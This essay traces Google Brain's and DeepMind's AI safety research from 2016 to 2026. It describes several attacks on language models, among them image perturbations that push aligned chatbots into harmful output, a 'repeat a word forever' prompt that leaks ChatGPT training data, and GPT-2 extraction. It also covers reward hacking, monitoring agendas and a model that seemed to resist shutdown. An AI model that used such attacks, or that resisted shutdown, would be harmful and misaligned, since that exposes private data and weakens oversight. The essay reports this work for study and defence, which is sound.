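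Concept research continued into the 2020s. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2021), a collaboration between DeepMind and Brain that included Kim, studied a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers tested when and where human chess concepts appeared in its network, and used matrix factorization to look for patterns they had not named in advance.

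### What Google stopped doing

| Date | Work | Authors' employers | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Integrated gradients | Google | Pixels of an input |
| November 2017 | Feature visualization | Google | Neurons and channels |
| November 2017 | Concept activation vectors | Google | Human concepts |
| March 2018 | Building blocks | Mostly Google | Neurons, groups and their effects |
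| October 2018 | Sanity checks | Google Brain, Berkeley | Reliability of saliency maps |
| March 2019 | Activation atlas | Google, OpenAI | Combinations of neurons |
| March 2020 | Circuits | OpenAI | Features and their connections |
| November 2021 | Chess concepts in AlphaZero | DeepMind, Google Brain | Mostly human concepts |

The table lists only the best-known projects, so it can't show whether Google's interpretability output rose or fell. It does show that the study of individual features continued at OpenAI after Google researchers published on it in 2017 and 2018 and led the atlas in 2019. This is what one would expect if a departure had ended a line of research. Olah's group was productive until he left, and no comparable group seems to have formed at Brain before the merger in 2023. DeepMind eventually built a team for mechanistic interpretability.

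Google did not, however, lose an established programme of research on circuits. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* took a step towards one by tracing effects from one layer to the next, but Olah published the first major article on circuits at OpenAI, with three coauthors who had not worked on his main articles at Brain. Brain clearly lost a small group with unusual skills, but nobody knows whether Olah would have developed the idea of circuits there.

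A defender of Google could reply that the remaining research was substantial but served different people. A doctor who relies on a classifier needs to know whether it uses the right signs of disease, and gains little from a catalogue of its neurons. Brain's researchers also tested explanations more rigorously than most of the field. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues acknowledged that many attribution techniques looked unreliable, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* gave people a way to identify those that failed.

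This is good evidence that interpretability at Google did not collapse. It is weaker evidence about safety, because concept activation vectors can only test for concepts that somebody has thought of. The atlas revealed that a shark detector relied on baseballs, which nobody would have thought to test. Safety researchers need methods like this to find unexpected behaviour in a model. Google lost most of its research of this kind, though it kept the research that checks a model against human expectations.

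Few of these methods are state of the art today. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that methods such as integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, such as predicting how a model will respond when an input changes. Feature visualization is hard to apply to language models, because a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. OpenAI and Anthropic later turned to other tools, such as sparse autoencoders. Researchers still use Kim's idea of representing a concept as a direction, and look for such directions in language models.

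Geirhos and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* that feature visualization has reliability problems too. They built networks whose visualizations showed arbitrary pictures unrelated to what the neurons did with real photographs, and found that ordinary networks process visualizations quite differently from natural images. Kim co-wrote the paper, so Google still had researchers who understood Olah's method well enough to find serious faults in it.

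## What happened to the rest of Google Brain's safety research?

Most of Brain's other safety research grew after Amodei and Olah left, but very unevenly. Between 2017 and 2022, Brain published a great deal on robustness and privacy, a little on safe exploration, and almost nothing on how to give a system the right objective or how people could supervise it. The five problems in *Concrete Problems* are a fair standard for judging this work because Brain's own researchers chose them.

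### The five problems after 2016

One paper on side effects stands out, *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), which came five years after the agenda. In it, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues at Brain and the French institute Inria trained a network to guess which of two observations from the same run came first. If a vase is whole in one picture and in pieces in the other, the order is obvious, so the change is probably irreversible. An agent can then refuse actions that look irreversible. In one test, it learned to cross a small grid without trampling the grass. But the method doesn't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones, so it could stop an agent from breaking an egg to make an omelette and still let it soak a carpet that later dries.

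Brain doesn't seem to have published any paper mainly about reward hacking in these six years, though the subject comes up in passing in a lot of reinforcement learning research.

Brain also didn't tackle scalable oversight directly. Its closest work was probably on LaMDA, a Google chatbot. Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers label responses as safe or unsafe, trained the model to predict the labels, and filtered out responses that scored badly. A modest amount of human judgement could therefore cover many answers. But the crowdworkers could judge an answer by reading it, and the harder problem is supervising work that people can't easily check.

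Former Brain researchers were working on that problem at OpenAI. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Of the problems on the 2016 list, this one looks the most like research that Brain lost, although Irving had worked on theorem proving at Brain and might never have taken up the problem there.

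Brain did more work on safe exploration. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained an agent both to attempt a task and to return to where it started. The agent keeps estimating whether it could still get back, and it abandons the attempt if the estimate falls below a threshold. The researchers mainly wanted to save people from having to reset the environment after each failure, but the rule also keeps a simulated robot from running off a cliff.

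Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, took a more mathematical approach, with authors at Brain, DeepMind and Facebook. Their agent has to

maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

where r_t is the reward at step t, c_t is a cost for doing something dangerous, and d is the most danger that the designer will accept over a whole run. They converted this overall limit into a limit on each step, which an agent can respect while it is still learning. The limit is only an average, however. If putting a wet mop in a socket costs 1 and d is 0.01, the agent may do it in one run out of a hundred.

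Distributional shift attracted far more work than the other four problems. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues at Google and DeepMind compared methods for estimating how confident a classifier should be in its predictions. As they made the test images blurrier or noisier, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and methods that seemed reliable on ordinary images often did badly on altered ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best, and about five networks were enough.

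A large group of Google researchers then found that standard tests can miss the problem. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in their random starting point. The models did equally well on the usual test but performed differently when conditions changed, such as when models that graded eye disease were given images from an unfamiliar type of camera.

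### Adversarial robustness

Goodfellow's group began with attacks that change an image very slightly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Brain organised for a leading machine learning conference in 2017. Some teams wrote programs that altered images, others wrote classifiers meant to withstand the alterations, and the organisers ran the programs against the classifiers.

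By the following summer, members of the group doubted that this was the right problem to study. Most papers assumed that the attacker could change each pixel by at most a tiny amount ε, so that ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a convincing case of an attacker working under that restriction and found none. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A spammer doesn't need to stay close to a particular original image, because any picture that carries the message will do.

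Gilmer and his co-authors sorted attacks by what the attacker may submit, from changes that nobody would notice to any input at all. They also warned that a defence that resists tiny changes but causes more ordinary mistakes could make things worse, because an attacker can look for those mistakes instead. Gilmer worked at Brain, but his co-authors Ryan Adams and David Andersen were at Princeton and Carnegie Mellon.

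*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* introduced a contest based on the criticism two months later. Classifiers only had to tell birds from bicycles and could decline to answer when unsure. Christiano, by then at OpenAI, was a co-author. Brown and Olsson announced the contest for Google in September 2018, so Brown was still at Brain then.

The field produced many more papers than working defences. Carlini (2019), then a Google researcher, said in his talk *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning* that the generation of human faces had progressed between 2014 and 2017, while people working on robustness were still announcing flaws in 2019 as they had in 2013. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen defences they took from recent conferences, mostly by designing each attack around the defence, which the defence's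 inventors had usually failed to do properly.

Brain therefore kept publishing on robustness after Olsson and Goodfellow left in early 2019. Probably its most useful result for safety came that same year, when Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connected attacks to distributional shift. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat near some image, and that adding random noise of size σ to each pixel value makes the classifier wrong with probability μ. The nearest mistake is then at distance

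d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the classifier fails on 1% of noisy images, d is about 2.3σ. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical noisy version is √150,528 × σ, or about 388σ, from the original. A mistake therefore exists some 167 times closer to the original than a typical noisy image is, and an attacker only has to find it.

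If this is right, a classifier that makes occasional mistakes on noisy images should also be fooled by tiny adversarial changes, and no special explanation is needed. Real networks came close to the formula's predictions. Ford and colleagues recommended that people who propose defences against adversarial attacks also test them on shifted data.

### Privacy and memorised training data

Google's privacy research was under way before Amodei left. Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, published within weeks of *Concrete Problems*, showed how to limit what a trained network reveals about any one example. At each training step they capped the influence of every example and then added random noise. The guarantee has the form

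Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where M is the training procedure, D and D′ are datasets that differ by one example, and S is any set of possible results. When ε and δ are small, nobody can learn much from the finished network about whether a particular person's record was in the data.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, measured what happens without this protection. They planted a made-up secret in the training text, trained a language model on it, and compared the probability that the model gave the secret with the probabilities of all the alternatives. They defined

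exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

where |R| is the number of possible secrets and rank is the planted one's position in the list. For a four-digit PIN there are 10,000 possibilities. If the planted PIN ranks 5,000th, its exposure is 1, about what chance would produce. If it ranks first, its exposure is about 13.3, and anyone who can query the model can recover it. Google applied the test to Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that finishes people's sentences, so this research reached a product.

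The best-known privacy result is from December 2020. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on public web pages, without planting anything:

1. They generated 200,000 samples of text by each of three methods, one of which started the model off with snippets from the internet.
2. They ranked the samples on six measures of memorisation. One compared the probability that GPT-2 gave a text with how well ordinary file compression could shrink it. Repetitive text is probable for dull reasons, but a probable text that hardly compresses has likely come from the training data.
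3. For each of the 3 × 6 = 18 combinations they picked 100 high-ranking samples, which made 1,800 in total.
4. They searched the web for each one, and OpenAI checked the matches against the training data.

Of the 1,800 samples, 604 were memorised, about a third, and the best combination succeeded 67% of the time. Forty-six contained the names of individuals outside news reports, and 32 contained contact details. Some of the text had appeared in only one document. Larger versions of GPT-2 memorised more than smaller ones, so the problem was likely to get worse as companies built larger models. Carlini, at Google, and Brown, who had returned to OpenAI, both worked on the paper, so these former colleagues were still collaborating after Brown left.

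Google researchers also found a partial remedy for memorisation. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) identified a 61-word sentence that appeared more than 60,000 times in a standard dataset. Models trained on the deduplicated data reproduced memorised text about ten times less often. But the problem remained, and in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) estimated that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

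### Does this work count as safety research?

Google's safety research looks very strong when AI safety is defined broadly. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, estimates that 31,270 AI safety articles came out worldwide between 2017 and 2022. According to ETO's *AI safety*, Google published 614 of them, second only to Carnegie Mellon's 675. Google's articles averaged 156.3 citations, compared with 45 for AI safety articles in general. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* ranks Google first by number of highly cited articles. These figures cover Google as a whole, so Brain's share is unknown.

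Such counts depend heavily on what they include. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which runs the observatory, divided safety research into robustness, interpretability and reward learning in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. Most of what Goodfellow's group published would qualify under that definition, but much of it would not under the rule in the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, took a position somewhere between these in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, where he called adversarial examples relevant to alignment but barely covered them because he hadn't been following the field.

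There is a decent case for leaving this work out. A classifier that mistakes a bird for a bicycle has no objective of its own, and fixing it teaches researchers little about a capable system that pursues the wrong one. Leaking phone numbers is a serious harm, but privacy lawyers already understood that kind of harm. Google also had strong commercial reasons to stop spam and protect its users' data, so it would presumably have paid for much of this research even if nobody there had worried about advanced AI.

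The case for including it is that these failures come from the same weakness. Developers train a system until it behaves well on the inputs they try, then trust it on inputs they haven't tried. Two papers from 2023, after the merger, make this argument look much stronger than it did in 2018. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) studied chatbots that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Existing text attacks didn't work reliably, but when a model also accepted images, the kind of slight alterations earlier used to fool image classifiers could make it produce harmful text despite that training.

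Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found something similar with memorisation in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). ChatGPT seemed to leak very little training data until they asked it to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and began to emit training data at 150 times its normal rate. They recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200. The training that made ChatGPT a polite assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it, and alignment researchers worry about hidden behaviour of this kind.

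If robustness and privacy count as safety research, Brain did much more of it in 2022 than in 2016, and the two departures look like a small loss in a growing programme. If they don't count, Brain had only a few papers on exploration and one on side effects, and it hardly followed up the best-known agenda in the field, which it had led. Counting robustness seems reasonable given what happened in 2023, but counting privacy is more doubtful. Even with both included, Brain did little work on objectives and oversight. That was already true in 2016, when it had an agenda on these problems but no series of results, so the departures probably deprived it of a programme that it might have started.

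### What an outside reviewer noticed

Starting in 2016, a pseudonymous analyst reviewed each year's AI safety research for donors, organisation by organisation. The reviews for 2018 to 2021 show how Brain looked to someone who cared mainly about catastrophic risks. The table counts the items the analyst described under each lab's name, excluding papers that other organisations led.

| Year reviewed | Google Brain | DeepMind |
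|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 8 |
| 2019 | No entry | 6 |
| 2020 | No entry | 4 |
| 2021 | No entry | 3 |

All three of Brain's items in 2018 were about adversarial examples: the report on the 2017 competition, the announcement of the unrestricted contest, and the paper by Gilmer and colleagues. The analyst liked the last two because they moved the field toward studying broader failures, closer to those that advanced AI might cause. The analyst praised DeepMind for its sophisticated safety team, and DeepMind's eight items included work on side effects and on learning rewards from people.

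Brain published most of the research on shift and memorisation in the years when its entries are blank, so the blanks don't show that its safety research collapsed. The analyst was short of time, focused on organisations that donors might fund, and thought that small donors could do little for any part of Google. The analyst also selected which DeepMind items to include, and one of the three for 2021 was about training more capable agents, which the analyst found worrying. Still, the analyst was well informed and looked for safety research every year, and saw a safety team at DeepMind but, after 2018, nothing at Brain that deserved its own heading. Olsson and Goodfellow, the people at Brain who had talked most about safety in public, had left by then.

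### The dismissals of Gebru and Mitchell

Google lost another group of researchers in 2020 and 2021, for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. They included Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, which studied bias and other social harms. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which both women co-wrote, proposed a short standard document describing what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. AI companies now routinely publish such documents.

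In late 2020, Google asked Gebru to withdraw *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) or remove the names of Google employees from it. The paper covered the risks of large language models, including their environmental cost and the biases they absorb from web text. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google replied in December that it accepted her resignation. She said that it had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and had gone to reviewers too late. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 and accused her of copying confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Samy Bengio, the Brain manager who oversaw the team, resigned that April. He had co-written some of Brain's early papers on adversarial examples.

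Most of the Ethical AI team's research was closer to responsibility work than to alignment, so Google's safety research lost nobody by the narrow definition in *Concrete Problems*. But Gebru and Mitchell had been willing to criticise the kind of model Google was building, and their dismissal must have made others at Google more hesitant to do the same.

Google had also changed its publication rules. Dave and Dastin (2020), in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, reported for Reuters that researchers now had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing sensitive topics, including sentiment analysis, classifying people by race or gender, and bias in Google's own services. Employees said the policy began in June 2020. In at least three cases, managers had asked authors not to show Google's technology in a negative light.

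The rules also affected technical safety research. According to Reuters (2021), in *Google to change research process after uproar over scientists' firing*, Carlini complained to colleagues about edits by Google's lawyers to a paper on language models that leak training data. The lawyers had wanted to change "dangers" to "risks" and "concerns" to "considerations", and had removed references to Google's technology. Google denied trying to control the paper's tone and said its lawyers had corrected inaccurate use of legal terms. It told staff that it would revise the review process by mid-2021.

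This makes any comparison extending past June 2020 hard to interpret. If Google's researchers published fewer critical papers in 2021 than in 2016, the exits to OpenAI are one possible cause, but so are the dismissals, the new rules and caution among those who stayed. Even if the number of papers held steady, the research could have changed, since the review altered how researchers described their findings and may have stopped some projects before they started. The years from 2017 to 2019 are a cleaner test, and in those years Brain's robustness research was already growing while its work on objectives and oversight was already missing.

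## Did DeepMind's safety team fill the gap?

DeepMind's safety team did much of the research on objectives and oversight that Brain neglected, but DeepMind didn't set it up to replace anyone. DeepMind formed the team in 2016, the year Amodei left Brain. It works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Rohin Shah, who now leads it, told Wiblin in December 2025 that safety was one of the reasons Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind, and that the company had spent money on the team without needing to. Shah has an interest in saying so, but DeepMind had the team well before Olah left Brain, which supports his account.

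### Before the merger

In late 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of eight small games in which an agent moves around a grid. Four of the five problems from Brain's 2016 agenda appear there almost unchanged. The agent learns from a visible reward, while a hidden score also reflects whether it behaved safely. In one game, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the quickest route pushes it into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck. This lowers the hidden score but not the reward. Leike and his colleagues tried two of the leading learning algorithms of the time, and neither solved the games satisfactorily. Although the games are tiny, they turned a list of concerns into tests that researchers could run on algorithms.

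The team also worked on solutions. Amodei and Olah's agenda had left open how to penalise a robot for breaking a vase without making it resist every change in the room. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed an answer in 2018, a measure called relative reachability:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the present state, s′ is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing, and |S| is the number of possible states. R(s, x) runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the faster the agent can get from s to x. Suppose the vase is whole in 50 of 100 possible states, and the agent could reach those 50 almost at once if it didn't break the vase. Breaking it puts them out of reach, so the penalty is about 50/100 = 0.5. If somebody else breaks the vase, the 50 states are out of reach whether or not the agent acts, so the penalty is zero.

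DeepMind's main agenda on objectives was reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues set out in November 2018. Instead of writing a reward by hand, the designer trains a second network to predict what people want. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one, and the network learns a reward r that fits these choices:

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^{r₁} / (e^{r₁} + e^{r₂})

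where r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards that the network gives the two clips. If the totals are 5 and 3, the predicted probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. The agent then trains on the learned reward. Leike had developed this method the year before with Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI, so Amodei contributed to DeepMind's central line of safety research after he left Google.

It is harder for a person to compare two computer chip designs than two clips of a robot. Leike proposed first training AI assistants on easier tasks, then having them help the person judge the harder one. For instance, a person judging a novel might use one assistant to summarise the plot and another to check the prose. A weakness of this approach is that an assistant's mistakes can carry over into systems trained with its help.

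Leike left for OpenAI in early 2021 to lead its alignment research. Irving had already moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, so Google gained a safety leader trained at another lab. By 2022 DeepMind had two groups working on alignment. One studied how an AI system might knowingly act against its designers' wishes. The other, Irving's Scalable Alignment Team, studied how to get systems to do what people want when people find it hard to judge whether they have. It helped build Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human preferences and a list of 23 rules. Testers who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time, about a third as often as with the model it started from.

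DeepMind's safety team filled a gap at Alphabet, but probably not at Brain. The two labs had separate managers until 2023, and DeepMind's alignment researchers had no obvious authority over the language models Brain was building, such as LaMDA. They could publish methods for Brain to use, but so could researchers at OpenAI.

### What the merger changed

Google merged the labs mainly to build better models faster. Fortune (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis became chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist. Google called Dean's new role an elevated one, while Fortune's sources said it moved him out of management. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis promised staff that the new lab would develop AI "more safely and responsibly". None of the past achievements they listed, from AlphaGo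 to the software framework TensorFlow, was safety research.

Brain had published almost nothing on alignment, and there is no sign that it had an alignment team to bring to the merger. Pichai and Hassabis left privacy, security and responsible AI in Google Research, the division that Brain was leaving, so the merger didn't put all of Google's safety work in one place. Some of Brain's best-known people did join the merged lab, Google DeepMind, including Been Kim and Carlini, who worked there until 2025. Goodfellow had already returned to Google by joining DeepMind before the merger.

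Google brought more of this work together in 2024. In February, according to cur.at, it formed an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment from existing safety teams and some new groups, but wouldn't say how many people it planned to hire. The same month, Britain's AI Safety Institute announced that Irving was joining it from DeepMind (UKTN, 2024). In April, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had already moved to Google's central Trust and Safety team.

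### How large the alignment team is

The main alignment group, now called the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to August, according to Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. The team therefore nearly doubled in about 20 months (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90). When asked its size, the team said that anywhere between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundary. That would put it at roughly 16 to 26 people at the end of 2022.

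These numbers leave out people who worked on adversarial robustness or on the safety of current products. Most of the safety researchers Google inherited from Brain would therefore not count, so relabelling them can't explain the growth. The growth could include people who moved from elsewhere in Google, which would make the team larger without giving Google more researchers.

Less is public about the team's size after 2024. In early 2025 the team said that it was short of people rather than computing power. Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertised jobs across all the team's research areas but did not give its current size. The team is almost certainly larger than Brain's alignment research ever was, but it may be growing more slowly than its rivals.

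### What the team works on

In 2024 the team had three main bets: helping people supervise capable systems, testing models for dangerous abilities, and interpretability. Shah and colleagues admitted that these did "not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk". For example, even perfect supervision during training wouldn't guarantee that a model behaves well in unfamiliar conditions, a long-standing problem called distributional shift.

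The team's answer was *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper from April 2025. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) introduced it to a wider audience in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. The paper sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people and systems, and concentrates on the first two. It proposes two defences against misalignment. Developers should first try to train a model that pursues the right goals, using better supervision and training on difficult cases. They should then assume that this might have failed, and monitor what the model does and limit what it can access, much as a company would with an employee who might be untrustworthy.

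Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, described work in seven areas:

| Area | What it tries to find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent control and monitorability | Whether people can catch a model misbehaving | Monitoring a model's written reasoning |
| Deep alignment | How training shapes Gemini's character | Training on artificial documents that describe good traits |
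| Interpretability | What happens inside a model | Detecting misuse from a model's activations |
| Amplified oversight | How weak judges can supervise strong systems | Debate |
| Alignment evaluations | Whether a model would sabotage its users | Traps built from real situations |
| Frontier safety | Which dangerous abilities a model has | Google's Frontier Safety Framework |
| Causal alignment | What behaviour reveals about an agent's goals and beliefs | A proof that generally competent agents must learn a model of the world |

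Amplified oversight is the clearest case of DeepMind taking up a problem that Brain raised and then dropped. Much of this work develops the debate proposal that Irving, Christiano and Amodei published at OpenAI. In their theory, a judge who can follow only short arguments can settle a very large class of problems (PSPACE) if both debaters play perfectly. Real systems don't play perfectly, and a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard pieces, one of which contains an error that the honest debater may be unable to locate.

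In prover-estimator debate, the team's proposed remedy, the opponent gives a probability for every piece of the argument instead of picking out the false one. The dishonest debater must then identify which probability is unreasonable, and it can't, because its own pieces are too hard to assess.

The experiments have been less encouraging than the theory. In 2024, Shah and colleagues reported that when the debaters had information the judge lacked, debate worked significantly worse than giving the judge that information directly. When nobody had extra information, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. The team also found only limited evidence that stronger debaters made judges much more accurate, which is necessary for the method to work on systems smarter than people. It blamed the judges, which were language models, rather than the debaters' arguments. Most of the team's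 newer experiments on debate are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether better judges have helped.

The team has also returned to reward hacking. A method called MONA rewards an agent for each step based only on whether an overseer thinks the step is a good idea, not on what it later leads to. The agent then gains nothing from a trick that takes several steps to work, even if the overseer would have missed it. It can still carry out long plans if the overseer can see their value in advance.

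### Sparse autoencoders and the change of direction

DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team came closest to replacing what Google lost when Olah left. By 2023 it was studying circuits in language models, a subject Olah's team had opened up at Anthropic after his work on image models at OpenAI. In one project it examined how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. The researchers learned a lot about how the model, after identifying the correct answer, selects the matching letter. That is a narrow skill, but the result showed that circuit analysis could work on a large model.

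Finding the relevant parts of such a model takes a lot of compute. The standard method, activation patching, replaces one component's activation with its value from a different input and measures how the answer changes, so 10,000 components require 10,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the changes from two forward runs and one backward run. Like the attribution method that Olah's group used at Brain, it treats the network as roughly linear, and it fails where the network is not. The team identified two causes of failure and corrected them.

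From then until early 2025 the team concentrated on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder searches automatically for the meaningful directions in a layer's activations that Olah's group had not known how to find in 2017:

1. Collect a layer's activations, x, from a large amount of text.
2. Convert each x into a much longer list of features, f = σ(W₁x + b₁), where σ sets weak features to zero.
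3. Rebuild the activations from the features, x̂ = W₂f + b₂.
4. Adjust the weights to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀ small, where ‖f‖₀ is the number of features that aren't zero and λ sets how much each one costs.
5. Look at the text that activates each feature, and try to work out what it represents.

A layer with 2,000 activations might have 16,000 possible features, with perhaps 50 active on any given word. Researchers hope that each of the 50 means something to a person, since single neurons often don't. Using fewer features at once makes the reconstruction less accurate, and the team designed two new kinds of autoencoder that improved this trade-off. In blinded studies, people found the resulting features no harder to interpret.

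In 2024 the team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer and sublayer of two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most university groups could not train so many. Shah and colleagues hoped the collection would make Gemma 2 the usual choice for outside interpretability research. Like Lucid at Brain, Gemma Scope let other people use the team's methods without Google's resources.

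The team then tested whether the features were useful, and was disappointed. Its best-known test, reported in March 2025, was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The researchers trained one detector on a model's raw activations and others on the features from a sparse autoencoder. The detector trained on raw activations performed better on kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. If the autoencoder had separated the model's concepts, its features should have made these prompts easier to classify. Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team found "primarily negative results" across a variety of tasks and moved most of its effort elsewhere.

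The team now takes what it calls a pragmatic approach, in which it chooses a practical problem and measures progress on it. Two kinds of work have come out of this:

- **Probes:** a probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates, for example, the probability σ(w·x + b) that a user is seeking help with an attack, where σ now turns any number into a probability. The model has already computed x, so the check costs very little. Google uses probes to guard against misuse of Gemini.
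- **Model forensics:** researchers investigate suspicious behaviour to find out whether the model had a bad motive. In one case, a model that seemed to be protecting itself from shutdown turned out to have received ambiguous instructions.

A linear probe closely resembles the concept activation vectors that Kim developed at Brain in 2017, since both test only for something people have already defined. Google has therefore moved back toward the kind of interpretability it kept when Olah left, and away from methods that might reveal a feature nobody had thought to look for. It changed because those methods performed badly in tests, not because researchers left, and the researchers who gave them up were among the people best able to judge them.

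Forensics can still uncover the unexpected, but only after somebody notices suspicious behaviour. The team hasn't abandoned sparse autoencoders entirely, since it later released Gemma Scope 2, a similar collection for the Gemma 3 models. But the search for unknown features falls largely to researchers outside the team, some of whom use its tools.

### Influence over Gemini

The team's move toward practical work affects its influence as well as its research. Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team used to avoid current problems with Gemini because these took a lot of effort to work on and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now works with the Gemini teams to get its methods into the product. It also helped write the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for deciding when a model's abilities call for extra precautions. A small group led this work for the whole company in 2024, and by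 2026 many teams across Google shared it.

No one is known to have had this much influence over Brain's models on grounds of alignment, but it has limits. Shah told Wiblin that Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, languages and safety, and that improving one can damage others in ways nobody predicted. Google can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. He advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile, and to explain exactly why a proposal won't harm anything else the company cares about. Shah was frank about these limits even though he had good reason to defend his employer. His account also suggests that a shortage of ideas is no longer the main constraint on safety at Google, and ideas are what a departing researcher would most likely have supplied.

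### The 2026 reorganisation

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Dean left the same day to start a company. In Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis presented his own move as a chance to help shape the arrival of AGI and said he would go on advising the lab's leaders. Neither man mentioned the safety teams. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported the change alongside a run of prominent exits and the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was then months behind schedule.

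Staff in London wondered whether Hassabis would keep any real influence and whether power was moving to Google's headquarters in California, according to Fortune (2026). The Financial Times, as relayed by insider.gr's *Google*, reported that control was moving there and that Google wanted to replace a culture of scientific research with a business built on AI products. If Shah is right that DeepMind had a safety team because its founders wanted one, the alignment team's position depended partly on a founder being in charge and could weaken if Hassabis loses influence. Shane Legg, another founder, was the team's executive sponsor in 2024, so it may still have a founder's support.

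In a second change, Google was due in September to move a different group, a responsibility team of about 90 people, from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on an internal email and message board discussions, describes the team's work as testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect users. Some members feared that they would lose access to Gemini's developers and would no longer know which questions to ask. Some requested transfers to research teams staying in Google DeepMind, and Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reported fears for the team's independence and its ability to spot cybersecurity threats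 in new models.

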